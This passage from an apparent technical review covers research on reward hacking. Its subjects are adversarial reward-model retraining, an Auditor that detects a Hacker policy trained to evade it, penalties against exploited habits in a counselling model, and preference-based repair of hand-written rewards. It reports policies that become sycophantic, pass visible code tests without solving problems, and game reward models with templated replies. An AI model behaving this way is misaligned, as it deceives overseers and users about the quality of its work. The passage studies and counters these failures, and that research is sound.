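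They then altered test responses by padding them, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than the conventional ones or those trained with RRM, although capitalisation was a slight exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the first data set and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, which is about three and nine more mistakes on 512 test pairs each. Policies trained on the retrained reward models were slightly less harmful and about as readable.

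Pathmanathan and Huang also tried a repair that takes less compute, fine-tuning the existing reward model on the error cases alone. Its accuracy on BeaverTails fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representation raised this only to 52.32%. The error cases did little damage when they made up about a tenth of the training data.

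One of the underrated "good" responses in the new pairs refuses to help with a cyberattack but is full of misspellings and stray capitals. Retraining correctly places it above a harmful reply, but that pair does not teach the reward model that a clearly written refusal would be better. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that this does no harm, because the starting policy does not write garbled text and training keeps the policy close to where it started. A weak KL penalty may not keep it close enough. They tested one round of repair and, unlike Bukharin and colleagues, did not measure how much longer a policy could train before its quality fell.

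### Detecting exploits instead of retraining

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector for the reward model's errors and leaves the reward model itself unchanged. A policy called the Hacker learns to raise the reward model's score while avoiding detection. The detector, a small network called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal representation of each response and estimates the probability A that the response is genuinely good.

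The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Preferred responses from the original data serve as the good ones. Hacker responses serve as exploits if they have a high value of

S = (1 − C) G

G measures how far the response's score exceeds that of the preferred response, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected ones. C measures whether, in the reward model's internal representation, the response lies in the same direction from the rejected response as the preferred one does. A response that scores very highly but lies in an unusual direction gets a high S. Beigi and colleagues also store earlier Hacker responses that the Auditor still misses. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) similarly keep errors from past generators when training a reward model to check steps in mathematics.

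In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by A^γ. With γ at 2, a response keeps 81% of its score if A is 0.9 and 4% if A is 0.2. The scores must be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small fraction would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues compared their method with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is the rate at which the policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

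| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Standard training | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker data | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's responses removed about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and nearly half of the increase in code gaming, but it considerably reduced helpfulness. The Auditor did better on every measure. But if the retraining used only the Hacker's data, the comparison may understate how well retraining can work, given how badly REFORM's reward model performed without its ordinary pairs.

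Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. They argue that the Auditor outperforms retraining because a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen during that stage, so a policy could in principle learn to get around it too. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to hold up because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, but a reward model that has been through several rounds of Adv-RM has also faced a policy trained to exploit it.

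The reward model already contained the information that the Auditor uses. Among 1,000 responses with very high scores, half of them exploits, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. It was less successful with unfamiliar kinds of exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, as did one trained on length with sycophancy, but neither was much better than chance at detecting code gaming. Beigi and colleagues add that the method may miss errors that come from the preference data, because it learns what a good response looks like from the same human choices as the reward model.

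## Retraining on the exploits of a counselling model

Adversarial searches such as Adv-RM and REFORM can find errors that a normal training run would never reach. Baldo and colleagues, mostly at the digital health company Sword Health, instead started from behaviours that a policy had learned while training on a reward model. They built preference pairs to discourage those behaviours, retrained the reward model, and trained a policy on it. Quality rose and then fell, as it had with the original reward model.

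### The first run

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open chat model with extra fine-tuning for clinical work. Each prompt was a conversation with a patient, taken from a private set of 10,000 samples, and the policy wrote the next reply as the counsellor. The reward model was fitted to preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. Training lasted 200 steps, with 16 replies to each of 32 prompts at every step.

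The external measure also came from Sword Health. In *MindEval* (2025), Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues have one language model play a patient with a detailed life story and the model under test play the counsellor. A third model rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five axes: clinical accuracy, ethical conduct, understanding of the patient, the therapeutic relationship and "AI-specific communication quality". Counsellor models lose points on the last axis for robotic phrasing, repeated sentence patterns and replies that feel templated.

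The reward model's score rose throughout the run, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 by step 200. About half of the decline came from the AI-specific communication axis, which dropped from 3.29 at the peak to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps. No other axis fell by more than 0.25.

An open model, GLM 5.2, both played the patients and judged the conversations. Two other models' ratings of the same conversations also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36, so the decline does not depend on one judge. The judge's instructions lower all five ratings if more than 10% of the counsellor's replies are longer than four sentences. Each conversation had ten turns, about five of them the counsellor's, so a single long reply triggers this rule. Long replies were among the policy's main habits, so some of the fall in every rating may reflect their length.

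The rule has some clinical basis, since one psychologist who rated conversations for MindEval had to reread long replies several times to follow them. But psychologists often disagree about what good counselling looks like. Pombal and colleagues had four psychologists compare models that had talked to the same patient, and each pair of psychologists agreed on the better model 53% to 76% of the time. A language-model judge agreed with individual psychologists 56% to 77% of the time.

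### The habits that earned reward

The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none at the start of training to about 60% by the end. In one test conversation, a patient who had been trying to stay calm admitted that irritation had taken over. The policy opened with "Okay", recapped the patient's week at length, praised them for noticing their triggers, suggested three exercises for a family brunch that morning and asked which felt workable. A policy trained with penalties for such habits only asked what the patient had done, said or felt as the irritation built up.

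Baldo and colleagues found 20 of these habits while training that second policy with their own method, Dynalize, in which a language model reads samples of the replies. Another model then checked the first policy's replies in 1,000 unseen conversations against all 20 descriptions. More than 90% of replies showed at least one habit. The average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start of training. The descriptions overlap, which inflates that average. Five of the 20 concern unrequested explanations of why a technique works, so one such explanation can count five times.

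Many of these habits do little harm in a single reply. Opening with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot measure how often the policy does it. Preference pairs have the same limitation, because they can teach a reward model that "Okay" is a bad opening but not that it is fine in one reply out of twenty.

In another run, Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer conversations would help. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, so it could have penalized a fourth "Okay" in a row. The MindEval score still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

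### The retraining test

To repair the reward model, Baldo and colleagues trained a new one on the original 30,000 or so pairs, plus about 15,000 pairs that each compared a reply with none of the 20 habits to a reply with at least one.

The original reward model ordered 78.48% of test pairs correctly and the new one 78.61%, so the new pairs had not made the model worse at ordinary judgements. But test accuracy is a poor predictor of what a policy will exploit. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on the new reward model, the MindEval score again rose and then declined while the reward kept rising.

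The new reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs that differ in one of the old habits would help explain this failure. If it ordered nearly all of those pairs correctly, the second decline must have come from other errors. Otherwise, it had not learned the correction from the new pairs.

### Comparing the old habits with the new

Baldo and colleagues also ran Dynalize with the new reward model. It listed 15 habits, which they describe as mostly different from the first 20, but the full descriptions overlap more than that suggests.

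| Habit found with the retrained reward model | Closest habit on the original list |
|---|---|
| Explaining the clinical evidence before asking a question | Unrequested explanations of how a technique works |
| Restating the patient's words before a question (two entries) | The same |
| Asking two or more questions at once (two entries) | The same |
| Building a choice of answers into a question | Offering a menu of options |
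| Interpreting beyond what the patient said (two entries) | Telling patients what they have realised |
| Elaborate hypothetical scenarios | Questions wrapped in hypotheticals |
| Prescribing a detailed action plan | Over-specified instructions |
| Praising the patient's own insight as "useful" | None |
| Replies of one or two words | None |
| Generic sign-offs | None |
| Asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it | None |
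| Abstract questions about inner experience | None |

Ten of the 15 entries have a counterpart among the original 20. Six of the ten describe almost the same behaviour as their counterparts, and one of those six has the same title, "Stacked multi-part questions". The last four match only loosely. Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find other ways to exploit a reward model after specific biases are corrected. Their lists also support a simpler explanation, that retraining left some of the original biases in place.

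The lists don't show how much of each happened. A habit became a candidate if it appeared under as few as two of the 16 prompts in a sample, so a habit on the new list could be much rarer than it was before retraining. Baldo and colleagues had already used the original 20 descriptions to count habits in the first policy's replies. Repeating that count for a policy trained on the new reward model alone would have shown which habits had become less common.

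Retraining may not have produced all five unmatched habits, either. The run with longer conversations used the original reward model, and its list of 13 habits includes inflated praise for the patient's insight and formulaic closing questions. Both resemble entries in the table that have no match on the original list, so two runs with the same reward model can produce different lists. The lists may also be more alike than the policies were, because the instructions to the language model that searched for habits include padding, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical examples.

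The very short replies are the best evidence of a new error. One of them, "Night.", ends a conversation without acknowledging anything the patient has shared. About two thirds of the original 20 descriptions are of bad habits that make replies longer. Replies without any of the habits were therefore probably shorter, and a reward model can fit pairs of replies with and without the habits partly by favouring short replies in general. Dynalize added very short replies to its list second, when it had only one other penalty, so the penalties are unlikely to have caused them. The list also contains lectures and long recaps, so the new model cannot have preferred short replies everywhere.

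### Why the new pairs may have taught little

To pass the quality check, every preferred reply had to score above the 75th percentile on the old reward model, so the old model already ordered many of the pairs correctly. If rejected replies were spread evenly across the whole range of scores and preferred ones evenly across the top quarter, the old model would get 87.5% of the pairs right. The true share is probably lower, because the old model favoured the habits in the rejected replies. Even so, much of the new data may have repeated information already in the original 30,000 pairs. By contrast, the target reward model misordered every pair that Bukharin and colleagues added with Adv-RM.

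The same rule can pass on any of the old model's biases that the descriptions don't cover. The sign-offs on the second list may have arisen this way, although they appeared with the original reward model, which suggests that the bias was there from the start.

GLM 5.2 wrote the descriptions, and a smaller language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, labelled the replies that matched them, so a third of the training data reflected these models' output instead of the psychologists' judgement of good counselling. The psychologists may have disagreed with some of the labels. For example, reflecting a patient's words back to them is a standard counselling technique, and how much is excessive is a matter of judgement. If the original pairs favoured a habit and the new ones penalised it, the reward model fitted to both would score that habit somewhere in between.

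This was also a single round of retraining with imperfect labels. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, some overoptimisation remained even after four rounds with correct labels, so another decline was to be expected. A repaired reward model can still be useful even if quality declines again, as long as quality peaks later or higher than before.

The test covered one kind of task, but there is evidence of persistent errors elsewhere. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models. They found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence remained despite earlier work on them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular models and biases caused by the order of answers. They tested the reward models directly, without a policy searching for errors.

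### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize leaves the reward model as it is and subtracts penalties from its score:

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ h_j(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x. The sum runs over the penalties active at training step t, and h_j is 1 if the judge detects habit j in the reply and 0 otherwise. Baldo and colleagues set λ, the penalty for each habit, to 0.5.

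Suppose reply A scores 1.2 and shows two penalised habits, while reply B scores 0.6 and shows none. With the reward model alone, A has an advantage of +0.3 and B of −0.3. The penalties reduce A's reward to 0.2. The average is then 0.4, so A's advantage becomes −0.2 and B's becomes +0.2, and training favours B instead.

GLM 5.2 reads samples of replies and can propose new penalties every five steps. A second check discards any proposal that an existing penalty already covers, and Dynalize adds at most one new penalty each time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then checks every reply against all active penalties in a single pass. Dynalize drops a penalty when no reply in a step triggers it. The search for new penalties runs in the background, so the policy does not wait for it.

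Other developers have changed the scoring criteria during training without using a reward model. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes an earlier method, OnlineRubrics, which has a language model compare pairs of responses at each step and adds the differences to a growing list of criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025) used criteria of this kind to train an 8-billion-parameter research assistant. Keeping the initial criteria fixed lowered its average benchmark score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. Even with changing criteria, a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results. Baldo and colleagues keep the reward model because it can capture qualities that nobody has managed to write down.

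They also tested Dynalize on creative writing. The policy wrote short stories for 12,414 prompts. Other researchers had fitted the reward model to human preferences between stories. The external measure, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, has a judge model rate 96 stories on 22 criteria and converts the ratings to a score out of 100.

| Task and reward | Peak | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
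| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Dynalize produced better policies than the reward model alone, both at their peak and at the end of training. Scores still declined after the peak, but the decline was less than 40% as large. In counselling, all three judges scored the Dynalize policy higher over the last 50 steps, GLM 5.2 by 0.45 points and the other two by 0.46 and 0.64. The Dynalize policy also reached higher MindEval scores in the longer conversations and with the retrained reward model, so a developer can use penalties after retraining too.

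It is unclear how much of the counselling gain comes from shorter replies. Most of the penalties discourage length, and so does the judge's rule about four sentences. Pombal and colleagues found that telling models to keep their replies short raised the average MindEval score, even without that rule. A run with the original reward model and a plain length penalty would show what the search for other habits adds.

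This objection applies less to the creative-writing results, because several of the 15 habits found there have little to do with length. One was garbled text, with stray foreign characters mid-sentence. In another, a villain or sceptic abandoned a lifelong position after one short speech. The stakes also kept growing, and in one story only a sheep prevented the destruction of a continent. Without penalties, the stories converged on a single galactic theme whatever the prompt.

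### Habits in the reasoning

The policy writes out its reasoning before it replies. The reward model does not score this reasoning, but Baldo and colleagues still found repeated patterns in it. In creative writing, for instance, the policy began to name the Reddit forum that the prompts came from. The researchers point out that the reply depends on the reasoning before it, so patterns that earn reward in the reply can carry over into the reasoning. In the usual form of this training, the whole output also shares one advantage, so training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a well-scored reply.

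Developers read a model's reasoning to monitor it, and they may learn less from it when it is repetitive. Preference pairs that contain only replies cannot directly correct repetitive reasoning. The Dynalize judge does not see the reasoning either, but Baldo and colleagues report that penalizing the replies also suppressed patterns in the reasoning.

### What the penalties cost and miss

The judge has to check every reply, about 100,000 in a run. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge this overhead but say their approach takes less compute than retraining, which requires a new reward model and a new policy run. That is true of a single run, but a developer who trains many policies would need to run the judge for each one, while a retrained reward model takes no more compute to use than the old one.

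Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared in the policy's replies, a limitation Baldo and colleagues list. The share of replies opening with "Okay" at first grew just as it did without penalties. The penalty for this opening came only at step 47, almost a quarter of the way through training. A rare failure with serious consequences, such as dangerous advice to one kind of patient, might never appear under two prompts in the same small sample.

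A habit can also become too common for a penalty to work well, because a penalty on every reply in a group cancels out when the advantages are computed. If 99% of stories share a theme, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain only stories with that theme.

Dropping a penalty can let a habit return. A habit that appears in one of every 200 replies has about an 8% chance of being absent from all 512 replies in a step, so Dynalize will probably drop its penalty within a few dozen steps. The search covers only 32 replies at a time, so it is unlikely to find the habit again until it is much more common. In creative writing, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

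The five penalties for unrequested explanations, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, suggest another weakness. The check for duplicates may have let rewordings through, in which case a reply that matches all five loses 2.5 points for one fault. Or the policy may have learned to give explanations that the existing descriptions did not quite cover. That would be a small version of the problem with retraining, where the policy adapted to each correction while the reward model continued to favour the underlying habit.

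## Correcting a hand-written reward with a small number of preferences

Dynalize adds penalties that a language model has put into words. A developer can also learn a correction from preference pairs and keep the original reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this for hand-written reward functions, such as one that favors high average speed in a fleet of self-driving cars. Such a function may be roughly right but badly wrong in a few situations, and fitting a new one would discard the parts that work.

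Their method is called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). When an action a takes the system from state s to state s′, the policy receives

corrected reward = r₀(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where r₀ is the hand-written reward and g is a neural network that supplies the correction.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, for robot control. In a simulated button-pressing task, the existing reward was learned from demonstrations. Fine-tuning that reward on preferences led to a 20% success rate, while freezing it and learning a correction led to 100%. *CoRe* (2026) adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward, using feedback from a model that interprets images. PBRR differs from *Residual Reward Models* in the comparisons it collects and in the loss it uses to learn from them.

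### One round of repair

Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the corrected reward. In the first round, g is zero everywhere.
2. Record a number of trajectories, each normally one complete episode, from this policy and the same number from a reference policy. The reference can be an older controller or a policy that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask for a preference between every trajectory in one set and every trajectory in the other.
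4. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

The policy also restarts each round, in most tasks from the reference policy's parameters. Combining pooled comparisons with a restarted policy also worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations.

### A loss that lowers before it raises

The loss treats a pair differently depending on whether the original reward already ranks it correctly. Let g(τ) be the total correction along a trajectory τ, with later steps counting slightly less. The loss is

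L = L_pref + λ₁ · mean[ g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² ] + λ₂ · mean[ g(τ_good)² ]

The first term is the usual preference loss, applied to the corrected reward. The second penalises any correction to either trajectory in pairs that the original reward ranks correctly. The third applies to misranked pairs and penalises corrections only to the trajectory that the annotator preferred. Because corrections to the other trajectory are not penalised, lowering its reward is the least penalised way to fix a misranking.

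Suppose the reference policy produces trajectory A, with an original return (total reward) of 3, and the current policy produces trajectory B, an exploit with a return of 5. The annotator prefers A. The original reward gives that choice a probability of 0.12, so the preference loss is 2.13. Changing the difference between A's return and B's from −2 to +2 raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. The preference loss depends only on this difference, so on its own it raises A's return and lowers B's by equal amounts. With the third term and a weight of 10, A's correction never exceeds 0.05, and almost all of the change is to B's return.

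The choice matters for trajectories that nobody has compared. Suppose one of these, C, is better than A and has an original return of 4.

| Trajectory | True return | Original reward | Preference loss alone | PBRR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the reference policy | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B, the exploit | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| C, not yet compared | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With the preference loss alone, A now has the highest return and the next policy imitates the reference. With PBRR's loss, C has the highest return and the next policy finds C after a single comparison. The example treats the three corrections as independent. In a real task, trajectories share states, so lowering B's return can also lower C's.

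This works well when the original reward is too high for bad behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe this is the case in most published examples of reward hacking. To let the labels override that assumption, they divide both weights, initially 10, by the number of pairs that the original reward ranks correctly, so each weight is 0.05 after 200 such pairs.

### Four tasks with known true rewards

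Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which the original reward is known to cause reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Cheap treatment that harms a diabetic patient | 1,521 |
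| Traffic | Pays for average speed, not short commutes | Self-driving cars block an on-ramp to keep the highway fast | 361 |
| Gridworld | Counts tomatoes as watered if they look watered | The agent stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

A program labeled the pairs, picking the preferred trajectory at random with probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model assigns from the true returns. The number of labels is small only by comparison with other methods. A pandemic round compares each of 79 trajectories from one policy with each of 79 from the other, which makes 6,241 pairs. A person who needed a minute per pair would take 104 hours to label them.

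One of the five baselines trained on the original reward with a penalty for moving away from the states or actions typical of the reference policy. The penalty comes from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which defines reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour but stops correlating under training. Two baselines learned a reward from scratch, one with Christiano and colleagues' method and the other with the same kind of penalty. The last two learned an additive correction with the ordinary preference loss, one following Cao and colleagues and the other adding the penalty.

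Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scaled true returns so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. PBRR finished well above 0 in all four tasks. After two rounds, it was clearly ahead of every baseline in the pandemic, glucose and gridworld tasks, and level with Christiano and colleagues' method in traffic. Those two rounds used 722 comparisons in traffic and gridworld, 3,042 in glucose and 12,482 in the pandemic task. No baseline had overtaken PBRR by the end.

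Some baselines eventually caught up, but their returns fluctuated from round to round. Without the true reward, a developer would not know which round to stop at.

The first results came from three random seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more, running most tasks for fewer rounds. With the added seeds, PBRR was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round on every task except traffic, and it was never significantly worse once labelling had begun. One significant round out of several is a lenient test, but PBRR's average results were also better than or tied with the baselines' from the second round on.

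The researchers also used the true reward to choose the penalties for the constrained baselines, which helped those baselines. They write that PBRR never used such privileged information. But they chose the network settings for every method, including PBRR, using comparisons that involved a policy trained on the true reward, and a developer with a real task would not have that policy.

### Which comparisons, and which loss

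The gridworld shows why the choice of trajectories to compare matters. Under Cao and colleagues' method, the policy headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. Labels on its own trajectories favoured the ones that watered more of these three, so the correction raised the reward for that part of the grid. The next policy went there again, and the data never included the tomatoes elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method succeeds on robots because the original rewards in those tasks already lead the policy towards the goal.

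Giving this baseline PBRR's loss closed the gap only in the traffic task. The gaps that remained in the other tasks are the main evidence that the choice of comparisons matters. In another test, the researchers kept PBRR's loss but drew both trajectories from the current policy in half of the pairs. This made early results worse in the gridworld and pandemic tasks and later results worse in the glucose task, though in the pandemic task this version eventually did better than standard PBRR.

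The reference policy does not have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked about as well as the realistic ones, so it seems to help mainly by behaving differently from the exploit. Wolf and colleagues' worst runs seem to have lacked this contrast, and a reference policy is a very easy way to provide it.

To test the loss, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept PBRR's comparisons but used only the preference term of the loss. Returns were lower and less stable in all four tasks. In the gridworld, the reference policy waters three tomatoes, and the correction raised the reward for watering those three. The new policy then copied the reference policy and ignored the other tomatoes, as in the example with A, B and C.

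Removing just one of the two penalties did less damage than removing both, and it hurt only in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Protecting correctly ranked pairs mattered more in the pandemic task, while protecting the preferred trajectory in misranked pairs mattered more in the glucose task. In the gridworld, either penalty was enough, so lowering the bad trajectory's reward before raising the good one's is not essential even in the task that best illustrates the idea.

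A reward learned from scratch can introduce errors that the hand-written reward never had. In the gridworld, the true reward counts only the first visit to a tomato square. After 1,800 comparisons, many of which favored the trajectory that visited more tomatoes, Christiano and colleagues' method learned to reward standing on a tomato square, so the policy stayed on one square for the rest of the episode.

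### Training longer on the repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done with their Atari reward models. The new policies came close to the best achievable return in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. When training ran longer than it had during repair, returns held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the glucose task.

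The glucose reward therefore still contained an error that the shorter training runs had not exposed, so PBRR had postponed the failure. The good results on the other two tasks hold only for the training lengths tested. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for no longer than the policies used to repair the reward.

### When the original reward is too low

PBRR has more trouble with good behaviour that the original reward undervalues. The earlier example could also include a trajectory D, with a true return of 3 but an original return of only 2. After the first correction, the policy produces C, which has a corrected return of 4. The annotator prefers C to A, as the reward predicts, so the loss discourages any further change. The policy therefore keeps producing C, every later round repeats the same comparison, and the annotator never sees D.

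Reducing the penalty weights does not help, because no label covers D, and none can until someone tries it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example and acknowledge that the version of PBRR in their experiments can fail this way.

They also ran three tests with rewards that they call pessimistic, meaning too low:

- In the gridworld, the reward punished visits to three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR came close to the best return but needed more comparisons than before.
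- In traffic, they took the true reward and removed the part that pays for speed. One round repaired it.
- In the pandemic task, they took the true reward and made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller.

The pandemic test does not fit the label, because a smaller penalty makes the reward higher in every state with critical cases, which meets the paper's definition of an optimistic reward. The policy will overuse behaviour that leads to critical cases, and PBRR can correct this by lowering the reward for that behaviour. The other two tests do fit the label, and PBRR succeeded in both, perhaps because the policies still tried the undervalued behaviour by chance.

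Cao and colleagues report that their method is robust even when the original reward is reversed. But they rescale the original reward to a standard deviation of one and limit the correction at each step to between −1 and 1, so the labels cannot change the order of two steps whose original rewards differ by more than two standard deviations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept this limit when they used the method as a baseline, although PBRR's correction has no such limit. This would have weakened the baseline if the rewards in their tasks were much larger than one.

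When the researchers replaced the gridworld reward with a randomly initialised network, which carries no information about the task, PBRR did not get close to the best return. They recommend learning from scratch in that case. Performance in the gridworld also fell when they doubled the noise setting for the preference labels. With this change, the program's accuracy on a pair it had labelled correctly 90% of the time dropped to 75%.

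### What the regret bound covers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on regret for a version of PBRR with an extra rule for exploration. They adapt a proof by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, who studied learning from comparisons of trajectories. Each round t compares trajectories from two policies, and the regret over T rounds is

R_T = Σ [ J(π*) − ½ J(π_t¹) − ½ J(π_t²) ]

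Here J is a policy's average true return and π* is the best policy. The bound grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many rounds can thus double the total regret, but the average per round halves. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The task has a finite number of states and actions.
- A trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features, and only the weights are unknown.
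- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to true returns.
- The weights and features have known maximum sizes.

Under the extra rule, PBRR keeps a list of every policy that could still be the best, given the labels so far, and finds the two listed policies whose difference in features is most uncertain. It compares its current policy with the reference policy only if both are on the list and the uncertainty about their difference in features is more than 1/C of the uncertainty for the most uncertain pair, where C is a constant of at least 1. Otherwise it compares the most uncertain pair.

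The bound is C times the bound for Pacchiano and colleagues' approach. It is tightest at C = 1, where the rule always picks the most uncertain pair and the reference policy has no special role. The bound does not depend on the quality of the original reward. The theorem therefore limits how much PBRR can lose by favouring the reference policy, but gives no reason to expect PBRR to need fewer labels. The evidence that it needs fewer comes from experiments run with the exploration rule switched off.

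A separate theorem for the version without the rule assumes unlimited data and noiseless labels based on how far each action falls short of the best one. Under these assumptions, the policy does at least as well as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. This guarantee is very weak if the reference policy is random.

The researchers checked the √T bound on three random problems, each with six states, three actions and 729 possible policies. Regret grew more slowly than √T over the second half of 50,000 rounds. They had to shrink the theorem's margin of uncertainty to get this result, because an overly wide margin never rules out any policy.

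For a neural reward model of text, the theorem for known dynamics is the relevant one, because the effect of adding a word to a text is known exactly. Its bound does not grow with the number of possible texts. The second assumption is the main obstacle, because a neural network learns its features along with the weights, which leaves no fixed list of features from which to compute the uncertainty. Freezing every layer except the last would provide such a list, but human judgement would then have to be a weighted sum of those features. Listing every policy that might still be best is also impossible for a language model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left the rule out because they consider this step intractable even for their own larger tasks.

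The bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible return, because when one option in a pair is much better than the other, the label carries almost no information about how much better it is. The constant is about 405 when the largest return is 6, as in the random problems, and about 22,000 when it is 10.

Human labels may not follow the assumed model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* points to doubts that people judge short clips by the reward collected in them. For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly compared complete trajectories, although this makes it harder to work out which step caused a bad result.

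PBRR's experiments include no text, but Fein and colleagues have corrected existing language reward models after training. They report that their method, mechanistic reward shaping, needs few labels and reduces the biases it targets without making the reward model worse. It is meant for simple biases that come from spurious correlations. An undeserved preference for long answers may be simple enough, but a habit such as telling patients what they have realised may not be, because it depends on what the patient said.

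## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues freeze each correction while the next policy trains on it, and most of the other loops also keep the reward model fixed during policy training. A developer can instead update it every few steps, inside a single run, so that it never falls far behind the policy. Christiano and colleagues' Atari system did this with human labels in 2017. (Dynalize also changes the reward during a run, but only through its penalties, while the reward model stays fixed.)

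Updating the reward model during a run changes the policy's objective while it is still learning. A response that earned a high score at step 100 may earn a low one at step 110, partly because the policy's outputs in between changed the reward model. With separate rounds, the policy has thousands of steps to adapt to one reward model.

Scores from different versions of the reward model are also not comparable, because only differences between scores matter. If an update adds three points to every score, the policy trains as before, but a plot of the average reward jumps by three points although the policy has not improved, and a response that used to score 0 now meets a target score of 3. An update that doubles the gaps between scores doubles the advantages, which halves the relative strength of a KL penalty unless the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the scores, as GRPO does.

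The labels also have to be quick to produce. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) made ten passes over 10,000 mathematics questions and could add one preference pair each time a question came up, or up to 100,000 pairs in total. A person labeling one pair a minute would need almost 1,700 hours to label that many. Labels for this kind of training therefore usually come from a program, an existing data set or another model, and their source largely determines which errors the updates can correct.

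### A video generator with a frozen reward model

*CoRe*, a 2026 paper by Zhaolong Su and colleagues, applies these updates to video generation. (The method shares only its name with the reward-correction method in the previous section.) The policy is Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters that turns a text prompt into a short video. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, working on a compressed form of the video called latents. Decoding latents into pixels takes a lot of computation, so the reward model scores the latents directly, while they are still noisy. The reward model reuses part of the policy's network and adds a small head that outputs the score.

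This set-up makes reward hacking unusually fast. Latents are continuous numbers, so the training algorithm can compute how each one should change to raise the score, and pass that information back to the generator through the last denoising step. A language model samples separate words, and its training algorithm receives only a score for the whole response.

Su and colleagues first trained the generator on a frozen reward model fitted to preference pairs. The score reached about 0.95 out of 1 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed a grid pattern by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. In a second version, the generator also kept training on real videos, which restrains it much as a KL penalty would, and the videos deteriorated more slowly.

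| Step | Average reward | Videos with clear motion | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 28% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

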